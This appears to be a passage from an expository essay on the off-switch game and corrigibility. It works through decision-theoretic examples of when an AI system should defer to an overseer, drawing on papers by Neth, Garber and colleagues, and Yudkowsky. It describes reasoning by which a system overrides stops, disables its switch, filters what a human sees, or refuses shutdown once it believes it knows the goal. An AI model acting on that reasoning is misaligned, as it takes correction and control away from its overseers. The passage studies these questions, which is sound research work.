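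Mistakes about facts are also harder to rule out. In the basic game, the human knows her own utility by definition, but the pharmacist relies on a laboratory for facts about a patient's drug reactions, and the laboratory can make mistakes. The system may also have information about the patient that the pharmacist lacks. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a later version of the game, by Garber and colleagues, in which each side makes its own observations.

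Finally, the system may be able to get the facts from somewhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that, in their model, the robot can learn about the objective only from the human's use of the switch. If there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. An assistant would find it hard to discover what its user wants without asking her, but a laboratory could easily send its results straight to the hospital's system.

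## Misleading signals and agents that avoid information

Good's theorem gives an agent a reason to listen to the pharmacist but not to obey. An agent that defers gives up the option of carrying on after hearing "stop". That option is worthless if the pharmacist never makes mistakes. Neth points out that it can be valuable when an overseer's signals can mislead, so an agent may then do better to keep it.

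### How reliable the overseer has to be

In the second version of the hotel example, with values from −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5 if the user always answers correctly. But the assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying to it, or to herself, about what she wants. Neth calculates that if the answer it hears is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking.

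Suppose the error rate is 2%. In 1,000 cases like this, she would like the hotel in 900 and dislike it in 100. She correctly refuses 98 of the bookings she would dislike and mistakenly refuses 18 that she would like. A good booking is worth 45 to her on average, and a bad one is worth −5. Overriding all 116 refusals would therefore gain 810 and lose 490, so deferring is worth slightly less per case (39.7) than booking outright (40). Listening and then deciding is worth the same as booking outright, because the assistant will book the hotel whatever she says.

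The same calculation works for other actions. Let *p* be the chance that an action is good and *G* its average benefit if it is. Let *q* be the chance that it is bad and *L* the average loss if it is. Acting and deferring lead to different results only when the overseer says stop. If the overseer misjudges good and bad actions equally often, at a rate ε, then correct stops save *qL*(1 − ε) on average and mistaken stops cost *pG*ε. Deferring is therefore at least as good as acting as long as

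ε ≤ *qL* / (*pG* + *qL*)

The threshold is 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, for the hotel and 5/14.9, or about 34%, for the dose. The system should give way even if the pharmacist is wrong a third of the time, because a severe reaction is fifty times as bad as a missed dose.

The two policies differ only when a stop comes, so the threshold also determines whether the system should override a stop it has received. If the system has reason to disable the button because of the pharmacist's mistakes, it has the same reason to ignore a stop.

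### Why confidence erodes deference

The threshold depends on how likely the system thinks a reaction is. If it puts the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the highest error rate it should tolerate falls from about 34% to about 4.8%.

| System's estimate of the risk | Highest error rate at which deferring is best | Best response, on that estimate, to a stop from a pharmacist who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
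| 1% | 34% | Withhold the dose |
| 0.5% | 20% | Withhold the dose |
| 0.2% | 9.1% | Override |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | Override |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | Override |

Sometimes the confidence is justified. If the risk really is 0.1%, then among 10,000 patients the pharmacist stops 9 of the 10 dangerous doses and 999 safe ones. Overriding all these stops would gain 9,990 and lose 4,500, so the patients as a group are better off if the system ignores the pharmacist.

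Now suppose the risk is really 1% and the system has underestimated it. The pharmacist stops 90 dangerous doses and 990 safe ones. Overriding these stops gains 9,900 and loses 45,000. The system reasons the same way as before, and it can't tell which situation it is in unless it has an independent check on its estimate.

With an imperfect pharmacist, the benefit of waiting disappears before the system is completely certain. Even if the pharmacist errs only 1% of the time, a system that puts the risk below about 1 in 5,000 expects to do better by releasing the dose without waiting. Neth likewise argues that an assistant that is confident enough will book the hotel without asking, however small the error rate.

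### Which mistakes the overseer makes

Stopping a good action and allowing a bad one may have very different costs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* gives a formula that keeps them apart. If the overseer stops a share *f* of good actions and allows a share *m* of bad ones, then deferring is worth

*pG*(1 − *f*) − *qLm*

One pharmacist might stop every dangerous dose but also 30% of safe ones, while another might stop only 1% of safe doses but miss 60% of the dangerous ones. In 1,000 cases, the first makes 297 mistakes and the second about 16. Deferring to the first is still worth slightly more, at 6.9 per dose compared with 6.8, and deferring to either is better than releasing every dose without asking, which is worth 4.9. A hospital that measured only error rates would wrongly conclude that the second pharmacist was much better.

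It also matters whether the mistakes are in clear cases or close calls. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models people who struggle to tell apart options of nearly equal value but rarely confuse very good options with very bad ones. Suppose the hotel user answers wrongly always and only when the booking is worth between −1 and 1 to her. Her error rate is still 2%, but she loses at most 1 from each mistake. Asking her is worth 40.49, so the assistant should ask. It shouldn't ask if the 2% error rate were the same in clear cases as in close ones.

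When people make mistakes like these, uncertainty is necessary for deference but doesn't guarantee it. The signalling paper tests this with 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 noisy comparisons. A version that kept only its best estimate never deferred. Three versions that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, and they made similar decisions.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two interacting machines that were unsure which of two games they were playing. In parts of the model, one machine preferred supervision more strongly as the human supervisor became less rational, the opposite of what one might expect. The result comes from a small abstract game, but it is a reason not to assume that conclusions about one machine carry over to several.

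### Agents that would rather not know

Everything so far assumes that the agent welcomes free information, even if it then ignores that information. Neth also argues that some agents would not welcome it. Good's theorem covers agents that maximise expected utility and are certain they will update correctly, but a designer might have reasons to build a different kind of agent.

One reason is caution. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets. The safe option pays $1,000 on every ticket. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Many people choose the safe option. But if tickets 12 to 100 paid nothing under either option, many of the same people would choose the gamble. This combination of choices violates expected utility theory, because in both cases tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option is chosen.

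The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory that permits an agent to prefer a safe option to a gamble with higher expected utility. Suppose the safe option is worth 1,000, and the gamble has a 1% chance of 0, an 89% chance of 1,000 and a 10% chance of 2,000. As Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) explain in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, the calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. In expected utility theory, the weight is the chance itself, so the gamble is worth 1,090. A cautious agent might use the square of the chance, which makes the gamble worth 1,000 × 0.99² + 1,000 × 0.10², or about 990, so the agent takes the safe option.

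Now suppose the agent can find out, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth 2,000 × (10/11)², or about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore has the same result as choosing the gamble from the start, which the agent considers worse than the safe option, so it prefers not to find out. Buchak (2010), in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, traces such cases to the risk of misleading evidence, which for some agents outweighs the likely benefit.

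Imprecise probabilities can have a similar effect. When the evidence is too thin for an exact figure, an agent might use a range of probabilities and judge each option by the worst average result the range allows. Suppose such an agent can bet on a fair coin, winning 3 on heads and losing 1 on tails. The bet is worth 1 on average, so the agent would take it. Before it does, someone who has seen the coin offers to reveal whether "the coin landed heads" and some unrelated claim are either both true or both false. The agent can say only that the unrelated claim's probability is between 10% and 90%. Whichever answer it hears, its probability for heads will then also range from 10% to 90%. At the bottom of that range the bet is worth −0.6, so the agent can see in advance that either answer will lead it to refuse a bet it now thinks is good.

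The third reason applies even to agents that maximise expected utility using exact probabilities. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* describes Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias. She thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the second toss will match the first. Watching the first toss would let her make a modest bet worth 1/3 on average. But she suspects that she might read too much into one toss and instead make a reckless bet that wins 2 or loses 10, for an average of −2. If she thinks the chance of overreacting is more than one in seven, she expects to do better by not watching, even if she would never actually overreact.

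Patients sometimes refuse medical tests for a similar reason. A small rise in a blood marker, well within the normal range, might lead them or their doctors to pursue unnecessary treatment. A machine would also have reason to doubt itself, since exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable for many large problems and any physical system can malfunction.

Even a very cautious agent has no reason to avoid a stop button held by a pharmacist who never errs, because deferring is never the worse choice. Caution can also favour deferring when the pharmacist sometimes errs. With squared weights, releasing the dose immediately is worth about −0.1, withholding it is worth 0, and deferring to a pharmacist with a 10% error rate is worth 6.9. The cautious system favours deferring more strongly than the ordinary one does because, in this case, the worst outcome comes from releasing the dose.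 If the worst outcome came from a mistaken stop, as with an urgent antidote, caution could make the system less willing to defer.

Self-doubt may also favour deference. An agent in Ann's position has reason to avoid hearing the evidence and then deciding for itself, but an automatic stop doesn't depend on how well the agent updates. Neth acknowledges that the two problems belong to different versions of the game. Misleading signals are the worry when the human's decision takes effect automatically, whereas a machine that decides after hearing from the human might avoid the information or ignore it.

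Committing to a plan can also make cautious agents value evidence again. Ye argues in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* that evidence gives an agent more plans to choose from, so an agent certain to follow the plan that looked best in advance should never prefer less evidence. In the lottery, such an agent could learn that it holds one of the first eleven tickets and still take the $1,000. Campbell-Moore and Salow regard this kind of defence as somewhat trivial, and the agent in the lottery does gain nothing from what it learns, but it no longer has a reason to avoid learning it.

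### Learning from imperfect orders

A machine that works with the same person for a long time can use their past decisions to work out which new ones are mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that estimates what the human wants from all her orders so far and does what seems best given that estimate. They prove that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. They suggest that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

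In the simulations, the second robot's advantage grew as it learned, and its obedience declined until it followed only the orders that were actually best. When the human was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain a larger advantage, but it took longer to do so because her orders revealed less about what she wanted.

These results depend on the robot having the right model of what the human cares about. When Milli and colleagues left some relevant features out of the model, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because the robot then obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

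For example, suppose a hospital system's model has no entry for pregnancy. A pharmacist who stops certain drugs for pregnant patients would seem to be stopping harmless doses at random, and would appear less reliable with each stop. The system would learn to ignore the stops that could have shown it what its model lacked.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for this kind of gap. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks whether it can find any preferences that would make each order sensible. If it often can't, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the test when its model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make sure robots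 "err on the side of obedience".

### When asking has a price

Overseers also have limited time. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, study what happens when each request for feedback carries a penalty. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns what a person wants by interacting with them. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up each mug and rinsing each plate. It would probably never do anything unwelcome, but it would need so much attention that it would be practically useless. A better robot would sometimes act without asking, while still shutting off if told to.

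In the dose case, asking a pharmacist with a 10% error rate raises the expected value from 4.9 to 8.4. If each review uses up pharmacist time worth 1, the system should ask. At a risk of 0.1%, even a perfect pharmacist would add only 0.5, so the system shouldn't ask. This is a reason not to request a review, but it doesn't justify ignoring one, because the time has already been used once the pharmacist has looked at the case and pressed stop. The hospital could therefore let the system release its lowest-risk doses without announcing them and still keep the stop button working.

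Freedman and Gleave also let the game last more than one round. Suppose there are 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the bad one, and the human tells it to shut off. The robot learns that this action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left to find a better one, so it stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes the other action. This happens because the human can only approve the proposal or shut the robot off. If she can also say "wait", the robot no longer has a reason to disregard a real shutdown command. A button that stops a single dose without shutting down the system would serve much the same purpose.

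Human mistakes and requests for feedback are hard to reduce together. People find long plans harder to judge than single steps, so a pharmacist is more likely to misjudge a month's treatment plan than one dose. Asking the pharmacist about one dose at a time leads to fewer mistakes but takes many more requests.

When Freedman and Gleave's robots failed, they mostly paused or fell back on cautious behaviour, and were unlikely to do what the human had just rejected. Freedman and Gleave therefore suggest that corrigibility might "fail gracefully". This doesn't apply to a system that rates the pharmacist as too unreliable to defer to, because the best option on its own estimate is to release the dose the pharmacist has stopped.

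### Whether the agent is right not to defer

Perhaps there is nothing wrong with that. If an overseer is unreliable, an agent that cares about the patient should sometimes go ahead, because always deferring would needlessly harm patients. The child in the self-driving car is a clear example. On this view, the threshold tells the agent when to defer.

Neth agrees that the agent can be acting rationally by its own standards, and that its behavior also looks fine from the outside if its prior (the probabilities it starts with before it receives the signal) is reasonable. But if the prior is strange, the same reasoning can look terrible. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make a machine safe even if nobody could specify its goals correctly. If deference depends on the machine's prior, designers have to get the prior right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

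Errors elsewhere in the design can also remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives scenarios in which this happens because programmers specify the possible reward functions incorrectly.

Neth doubts that designers could avoid the problem by making the machine assume that people never send misleading signals. Such a machine would do badly at many useful tasks, including negotiation games such as Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to deploy it in important roles. It would also draw the wrong conclusions from people's mistakes. A hospital system that assumed pharmacists were infallible would treat every dose they wrongly allowed as proof that the dose was safe, and might apply that conclusion to the next patient.

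The reply about priors is weaker for routine drug doses than for many other decisions, because a hospital can compare the system's estimates with what happened to earlier patients. If the system estimated a 0.1% risk of a severe reaction for each of 10,000 patients, and about 100 had one instead of about 10, the hospital would soon discover the mistake. It can also measure the pharmacist's error rate, though with more effort.

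No such record exists for a plan that nobody has tried. Neth borrows an example from Russell in which a machine has found a way to stop climate change that will permanently turn the sky orange. The machine is fairly sure that people would accept this and thinks it might misread their answer if it asked, so it goes ahead without asking. Even if it defers to people in almost every other case, one failure like this could be impossible to reverse, and Neth sees no good reason to assume that such failures would be rare.

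## When each side knows something the other does not

In the dose case so far, the pharmacist has known everything relevant that the system knows, and the test result as well.

Someone can also know more than the system in a weaker sense, by knowing more overall but not everything the system knows. For example, a pharmacist might know far more about a patient than the system does, but not know which preparation of the drug is in the syringe, because only the system has scanned the vial.

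An AI system loses nothing by leaving a decision entirely to an overseer who has all of the system's information. If the overseer knows more overall but lacks some of that information, deferring completely may waste it.

### When one side's information includes the other's

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) extends the off-switch game to cover both situations. The moves are the same, but chance first selects a state of the world, which includes everything that affects whether the action is good. The human and the machine each make a private observation, which may reveal only part of the state. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

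Garber and colleagues look for the pair of plans, or policies, one for the human and one for the robot, that together give the highest expected payoff. Waiting for a rational human was always a best choice in the original game, where the human knew everything the robot knew, but it is not guaranteed to be one in their game.

The machine's observations are *redundant* if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the human already observes. In symbols, for every state *s*, and for every pair of observations *h* and *m* that the human and the machine could make together:

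P(*s* | *h*, *m*) = P(*s* | *h*)

The human can be better informed than the system without knowing what the system observed. Suppose a pharmacist reads a handwritten form and the system reads a blurred scan of it. The pharmacist can't tell which digits are blurred in the scan, but the scan contains nothing about the patient that isn't on the form.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine's observations are redundant, always waiting is part of some best pair of policies. If the machine sees exactly what the human sees, she can work out what it would do in any situation and produce the same result with the switch, so the pair loses nothing if the machine always waits. Giving the machine a less detailed view can't raise the best payoff the pair can achieve, because the machine could already have ignored the extra detail. It also can't hurt a machine that always waits, because such a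 machine doesn't use what it sees. Always waiting is therefore still as good as any other policy.

This works even if neither side knows the full state. A pharmacist with incomplete information can still make the whole decision, as long as the system's observations add nothing to what the pharmacist knows. The theorem also holds in reverse, so if the human's observations are redundant, there is a best pair of policies in which the system never waits.

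### Deleting files with an assistant

When neither side's observations are redundant, always waiting can be a mistake. In the main example from Garber and colleagues, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. Legacy code is for version 1.0 and modern code is for version 2.0. Running the code has these payoffs, while not running it is worth 0:

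| User's version | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The worst outcome is running modern code on version 1.0, which crashes the computer. Legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, approving the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Across the four equally likely combinations, the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

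The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then runs on both versions, for +3 and −1, and modern code runs only on version 2.0, for +5. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the highest possible without further communication.

The user knows more on balance. The expected payoff would be 1 if she made every decision, and only 1/2 if the assistant made every decision without her. But the pair still loses 3/4 when the assistant defers completely, because on version 1.0 she refuses all code to avoid a crash, including legacy code that would have worked.

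### Why a better-informed user can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues use a second variant of the example to show that giving the human more information does not always make a machine defer more. In this variant, the user's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, with equal probability, and the assistant has code of type A or type B.

| User's version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
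| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If it is a 2, she approves the code. If it is a 1, approving would be worth −3/4 on average, so she refuses. The assistant does best to wait every time, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Suppose she can see the full version number. She still refuses on version 1.0, where approving is worth −2 on average, but she approves on version 1.1, where it is worth 1/2. These choices are right for code B but wrong for code A, which works on version 1.0 and fails on version 1.1. The assistant should therefore run code A without asking and wait for her decision only with code B. The expected payoff rises to (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3.

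The user's extra information is still valuable, because it would raise the payoff from 1 to 7/6 even if the assistant kept waiting every time. But she still doesn't know the type of code, and her decisions improve for one type while getting worse for the other.

Making the machine less informed can also backfire. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant can try to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If the programmer is a novice, the attempt is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether there are few, some or many bugs. If the programmer is an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. Only the programmer knows their own skill level, and only the assistant sees the number of bugs. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels should act without waiting for the programmer only when there are many bugs. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" should act in both cases, because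 the possible gain of 2 with an expert outweighs the possible loss of 1. It therefore waits less often, and the expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 10/6.

### What a request reveals

A machine that waits only in some situations reveals information by waiting. In the first file example, a user who knows the assistant's policy can infer from a request that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues call this implicit communication. When either side learns more, the most useful message may change, and so the situations in which the machine should wait may change too.

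This explanation is incomplete, because in both file examples the user would make the same choices if she ignored what the request revealed. More generally, each pair of policies allows the action in some situations and blocks it in others. New information makes new combinations possible, and the best one may involve more waiting or less.

The message matters more when it would change the human's mind. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to lift an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect a failing bracket that the operator can't see from the floor. A lift is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator puts the chance of a bad shelf at 30%. She would allow the lift, because on her estimate it is worth (0.7 × 430) − (0.3 × 840) = 49.

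Suppose the operator would allow the lift even if the robot asked, because she doesn't treat a request as evidence of danger. Asking would lower the payoff by 100 and change nothing, so the robot goes ahead and the stack will probably fall. If she knew that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop the lift. Tong concludes that designers should make requests credible, for instance by keeping them rare enough to be informative. Over repeated rounds, the operator could also learn from fallen stacks, or from a robot that keeps asking until she understands what its requests mean. The example assumes that the robot can only ask or go ahead. A robot that could cancel the lift itself would have another way to avoid the accident.

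If a human ignores what a machine's behaviour reveals, the machine can also have a reason to keep her uninformed. In an example from Garber and colleagues, the human faces one of three equally likely situations, and the machine sees one of two equally likely signals, A or B. The action is worth +1 in situation 1 and −4 in situation 3, whatever the signal. In situation 2, it is worth +2 with signal A and −3 with signal B.

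If she can identify the situation exactly, she approves only in situation 1, since the action is worth −1/2 on average in situation 2, and the expected payoff is 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in situation 3, she approves in situations 1 and 2. The machine can then wait when it sees A and shut itself off when it sees B, which raises the payoff to 1/2. A machine that could choose what she sees would do better by showing her less, even though its goals are the same as hers. If she understood that a request meant signal A, she would approve in situation 2 anyway, and the machine would gain nothing by hiding the difference between situations 1 and 2.

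Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues study this kind of filtering more broadly in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024). In one example, a user is choosing which version of a software package to install. The assistant knows which versions will work with the rest of her system but has no way to tell her. Its best policy is to remove the incompatible ones from the list she sees. If she knows this policy, she can infer that the remaining versions are compatible. Otherwise, she has fewer options and doesn't know why.

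### Telling the human what the machine knows

In the first file example, the assistant could tell the user which type of code it has. She would then run legacy code on version 1.0 and modern code on version 2.0, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This is better than the 7/4 the pair gets when the assistant runs legacy code on its own, and the assistant never has to bypass her.

Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the machine can report everything it has observed, its observations become redundant, so there is a best pair of policies in which it always waits. The payoff is also 2 if the user instead tells the assistant her version number and the assistant makes every decision, so the model gives no reason to prefer one direction of reporting to the other.

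Emmons and colleagues similarly prove that an assistant that can send the human unrestricted messages has no need to filter what she sees in order to inform her. They caution that in practice, communication takes people time and effort, and the two sides may not understand each other.

A limited communication channel can make a machine defer less than it would with no channel. This example adapts one from Garber and colleagues, with different payoffs. A drug comes in three preparations, and only the hospital's system knows which one is in the syringe. A blood test has four possible results, and only the pharmacist knows which one the patient had. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and withholding the drug has a payoff of 0.

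| Test result | Preparation A | Preparation B | Preparation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −30 | −10 |
| 2 | −30 | +20 | −10 |
| 3 | −30 | −30 | +15 |
| 4 | +20 | +20 | +20 |

With no messages, the system should always wait. The pharmacist approves only after result 4, which is safe with every preparation, and the expected payoff is 60/12 = 5.

If the system can attach one of two codes to a request, its best policy is to use one code for preparation A and the other for preparation B, and to give preparation C without asking. The payoff rises to 95/12, or about 7.9. If the system always waited, it would have to use the same code for two preparations, and its best payoff would be 7.5. With a third code, it can identify every preparation, so it should once again always wait, and the payoff is about 9.6.

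The patients do better with each added code, but the system goes from always waiting to waiting two times in three, and then back to always waiting. Making the first two preparations rare and adjusting the payoffs to match could make the system wait arbitrarily rarely with two codes. A hospital that wanted a deferential system but gave it too few codes could end up with one that seldom defers.

A designer could instead make waiting a higher priority than the payoff. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes ranking a machine's goals, with deference first, truthfulness third and success at the task last. Such a machine waits regardless of what each side knows. In the file example without messages, always waiting would reduce the payoff from 7/4 to 1. The truthfulness goal penalises false statements but not silence, so only the task itself could give the machine a reason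 to volunteer a useful fact.

### What the model leaves out

Garber and colleagues assume a single round, a rational human, free feedback and shared goals. Each assumption matters in a hospital. Pharmacists make mistakes and have limited time, and they deal with the same system repeatedly, so they can learn what its requests usually mean. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models many rounds, but neither side has private information.

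Shared goals make the machine's reports believable. A system trained to release as many doses as possible would have a reason to report that every syringe held the safest preparation. The pharmacist could then rely only on reports that someone could check.

The two sides must also find the best pair of policies, which Garber and colleagues prove is computationally hard in general. We shouldn't expect a busy pharmacist to work out what a request implies about every fact the system might have seen. Garber and colleagues also leave open how often examples like theirs arise in practice, and warn that the payoff in the model may not capture everything the human values. An assistant that avoids shutdown to maximise that payoff may not be doing what she would want.

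### A fact about the vial

Suppose the drug in the dose case comes in a standard version, which contains a preservative, and a preservative-free version. The test result shows that this patient will react severely to the preservative. The system has scanned the vial and found it to be preservative-free, but the scan isn't in the record. The pharmacist, who knows only that four vials in five are standard, estimates the value of releasing the dose as (0.2 × 10) − (0.8 × 500) = −398 and presses stop.

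If the system knew that the preservative was the pharmacist's only concern, it could conclude that the dose was safe. But the stop came without a reason. Suppose that for patients like this, 95% of stops are about the preservative, and the other 5% are about a danger that would cause a severe reaction with either preparation. The system has three main options:

| Response to the stop | Expected value |
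|---|---|
| Override it | (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 500) = −15.5 |
| Give way without mentioning the vial | 0 |
| Report what is in the vial, then let the pharmacist decide | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |

The last figure assumes that the pharmacist reads the report, decides correctly and causes no harmful delay. Overriding the pharmacist is the worst option, even though the fact the system knows probably resolves the pharmacist's concern. Deferring without reporting that fact is also a mistake, because a patient who could safely have had the drug will usually go without it. On Zimmerman's view, a system that could easily have reported the fact and didn't would wrong the patient.

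The system might also be mistaken about the vial. Even if it knew the stop was about the preservative, overriding would be worse than withholding the dose if the scan had more than about a 2% chance of being wrong. In the first file example, by contrast, running the code without asking would still be the best policy even if up to 37% of the code the assistant took for legacy were modern. Acting on private information is much riskier when a mistake does fifty times as much harm as a success does good.

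The system should report the fact itself, not just a new estimate of the risk. If it said only that the risk was 0.1%, the pharmacist couldn't tell whether it had taken the preservative into account or didn't know about the test. If it said that the scanned vial was preservative-free, the pharmacist could combine that with the test result and check it by looking at the label.

The system should also report facts that count against the dose. If the vial were standard and the pharmacist were about to approve the dose believing the vial was preservative-free, reporting the scan would be just as important. The system can't always tell which facts matter, since that may depend on a test result it hasn't seen. A workable rule is to report anything that could affect the patient's reaction and isn't in the record, preferably when it announces the dose, so that the pharmacist knows before deciding.

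Suppose the pharmacist reads the report, checks the vial and still says stop. The pharmacist now knows everything relevant that the system knows, as well as whatever prompted the stop, so the system can let the decision stand without losing anything that would help the patient.

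## When the agent has learned all it can from its overseers

When a system reports what is in the vial and lets the pharmacist decide, it is relying on the pharmacist to know something the system doesn't. It could instead find out what the pharmacist knows and decide for itself. If better information is the only reason to defer, an agent that can get this information has a reason to get it and then stop deferring.

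AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the corrigibility paper with Soares, set it out in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article for the explanatory website Arbital. His argument is about agents that are unsure what their goal should be, so it needs a different example from the dose.

### Why staying on can beat shutting down

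Suppose a hospital's AI system plans care for people with advanced illnesses. It is meant to serve the doctors' goal but hasn't been told exactly what that goal is. It starts with three candidates, each with a probability of one third: prolonging life, relieving pain, and giving patients as much time at home as possible. It believes the doctors know which one is right.

The system begins to lean towards prolonging life and plans accordingly. The doctors reach for the off switch. It concludes that prolonging life must be the wrong goal, which leaves the other two equally likely. We can score each outcome from 0 to 100 by how well it serves the right goal, using invented figures:

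| What the system does | Score if the goal is pain relief | Score if the goal is time at home | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep prolonging life | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to relieving pain | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to time at home | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise between the two | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and let the doctors plan | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on, find out the goal, then pursue it | 100 | 100 | 100 |

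Without the last row, the system should shut down because the doctors, though worse planners, would be aiming at the right goal. This is the case for making machines uncertain about their goals, but it has a limit even without that row. If a compromise scored more than 60, the system would choose it over shutting down. Arbital gives the example of a machine that can't tell whether it should make paperclips or staples. Filling the universe with half of each would probably score higher on its goals than anything people would do.

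In the last row, the system no longer has a reason to shut down. Even if it lost 30 points finding out the goal, staying on would score 70. If pursuing the wrong goal scores 0, a better than 60% chance of picking the right one is enough to justify staying on, and the system already has a 50% chance.

The problem also arises before the system has finished learning. A system that expects to learn the doctors' goal next month can predict today that being shut down would prevent it from acting on what it learns. It therefore has a reason to protect itself while it is still uncertain.

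Designers might try to prevent this by making the system believe that it can never learn the goal. Yudkowsky argues that this would undermine the system's reason for deferring. The system was willing to shut down because it expected the doctors to act differently depending on which goal was right. If they would, it can learn the goal by watching them. If they would act the same way in both cases, their plan must serve both goals fairly well, and a more capable planner could probably find a compromise that serves both better. If no observation could reveal the right goal, the system would treat the average of the remaining candidates as a fixed goal and act on it.

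So uncertainty makes an agent cautious only if the agent expects to learn more, as *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out. An agent can be very unsure of its goal and still have no reason to consult anyone, because it doesn't expect anyone to tell it anything useful.

### If the system has learned the right goal

Suppose the system stays on, correctly learns that the goal is pain relief, and refuses to shut down. The patients then get care worth 100 instead of 60 by the doctors' own standard. A participant in the LessWrong discussion calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible" and thinks its refusal to shut down would be fine.

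That seems right as far as the patients' care goes, but the doctors may also care about being able to stop the system, which the score leaves out. If they do, a system that has really learned what they want will count that too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the related point that an agent which cares about human preferences is unlikely to be indifferent to whether it evades an order that expresses them. We would expect such an agent to resist a shutdown request only if we assumed that it was badly confused about human preferences, even after people had stated them emphatically.

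However, this kind of confusion is possible, and the doctors may not be able to recognise it. A system that has learned the right goal and one that has confidently learned the wrong goal would both tell the doctors they were making a mistake.

### If the right goal is not on the list

Suppose the doctors' actual goal is to give each patient the care that patient asks for, which isn't one of the system's three candidate goals. The system assumes that the doctors choose the plan that matches their goal for 90% of patients and mistakenly choose each of the other two plans for 5%.

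Of the first ten patients, six ask for pain relief, three for a longer life and one for time at home. The doctors do as each patient asks. Under the system's assumptions, each choice is eighteen times as likely under the matching goal as under either of the others. The odds favoring pain relief over prolonging life are therefore 18³, or 5,832 to 1, and the odds favoring it over time at home are much higher. After ten patients, the system is 99.98% sure that the goal is pain relief, though nobody has that goal.

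The eleventh patient asks for a longer life, and the doctors object when the system plans for pain relief instead. The odds fall to 324 to 1, so the system is still 99.7% sure that the goal is pain relief and treats the objection as one of the doctors' occasional mistakes. Enough similar objections could convince it that the goal is prolonging life, which is also wrong. No number of objections could lead it to the right answer, because it has given that answer a probability of zero.

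The system still has evidence that something is wrong. It expected the doctors to depart from their goal with about one patient in ten, but on its own interpretation they did so with four of the first ten. Continuing may be right given the system's beliefs, but it is much harder to defend given its evidence, for the same reason that a misread record doesn't justify releasing a dose.

A missing goal can also cause trouble before the system has learned anything. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences will never follow an order, even the first, if no set of preferences in its model would make that order the best choice. A system will therefore ignore the off switch from the start if none of its candidate goals could make shutting down the best choice.

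### A sign error that no order can correct

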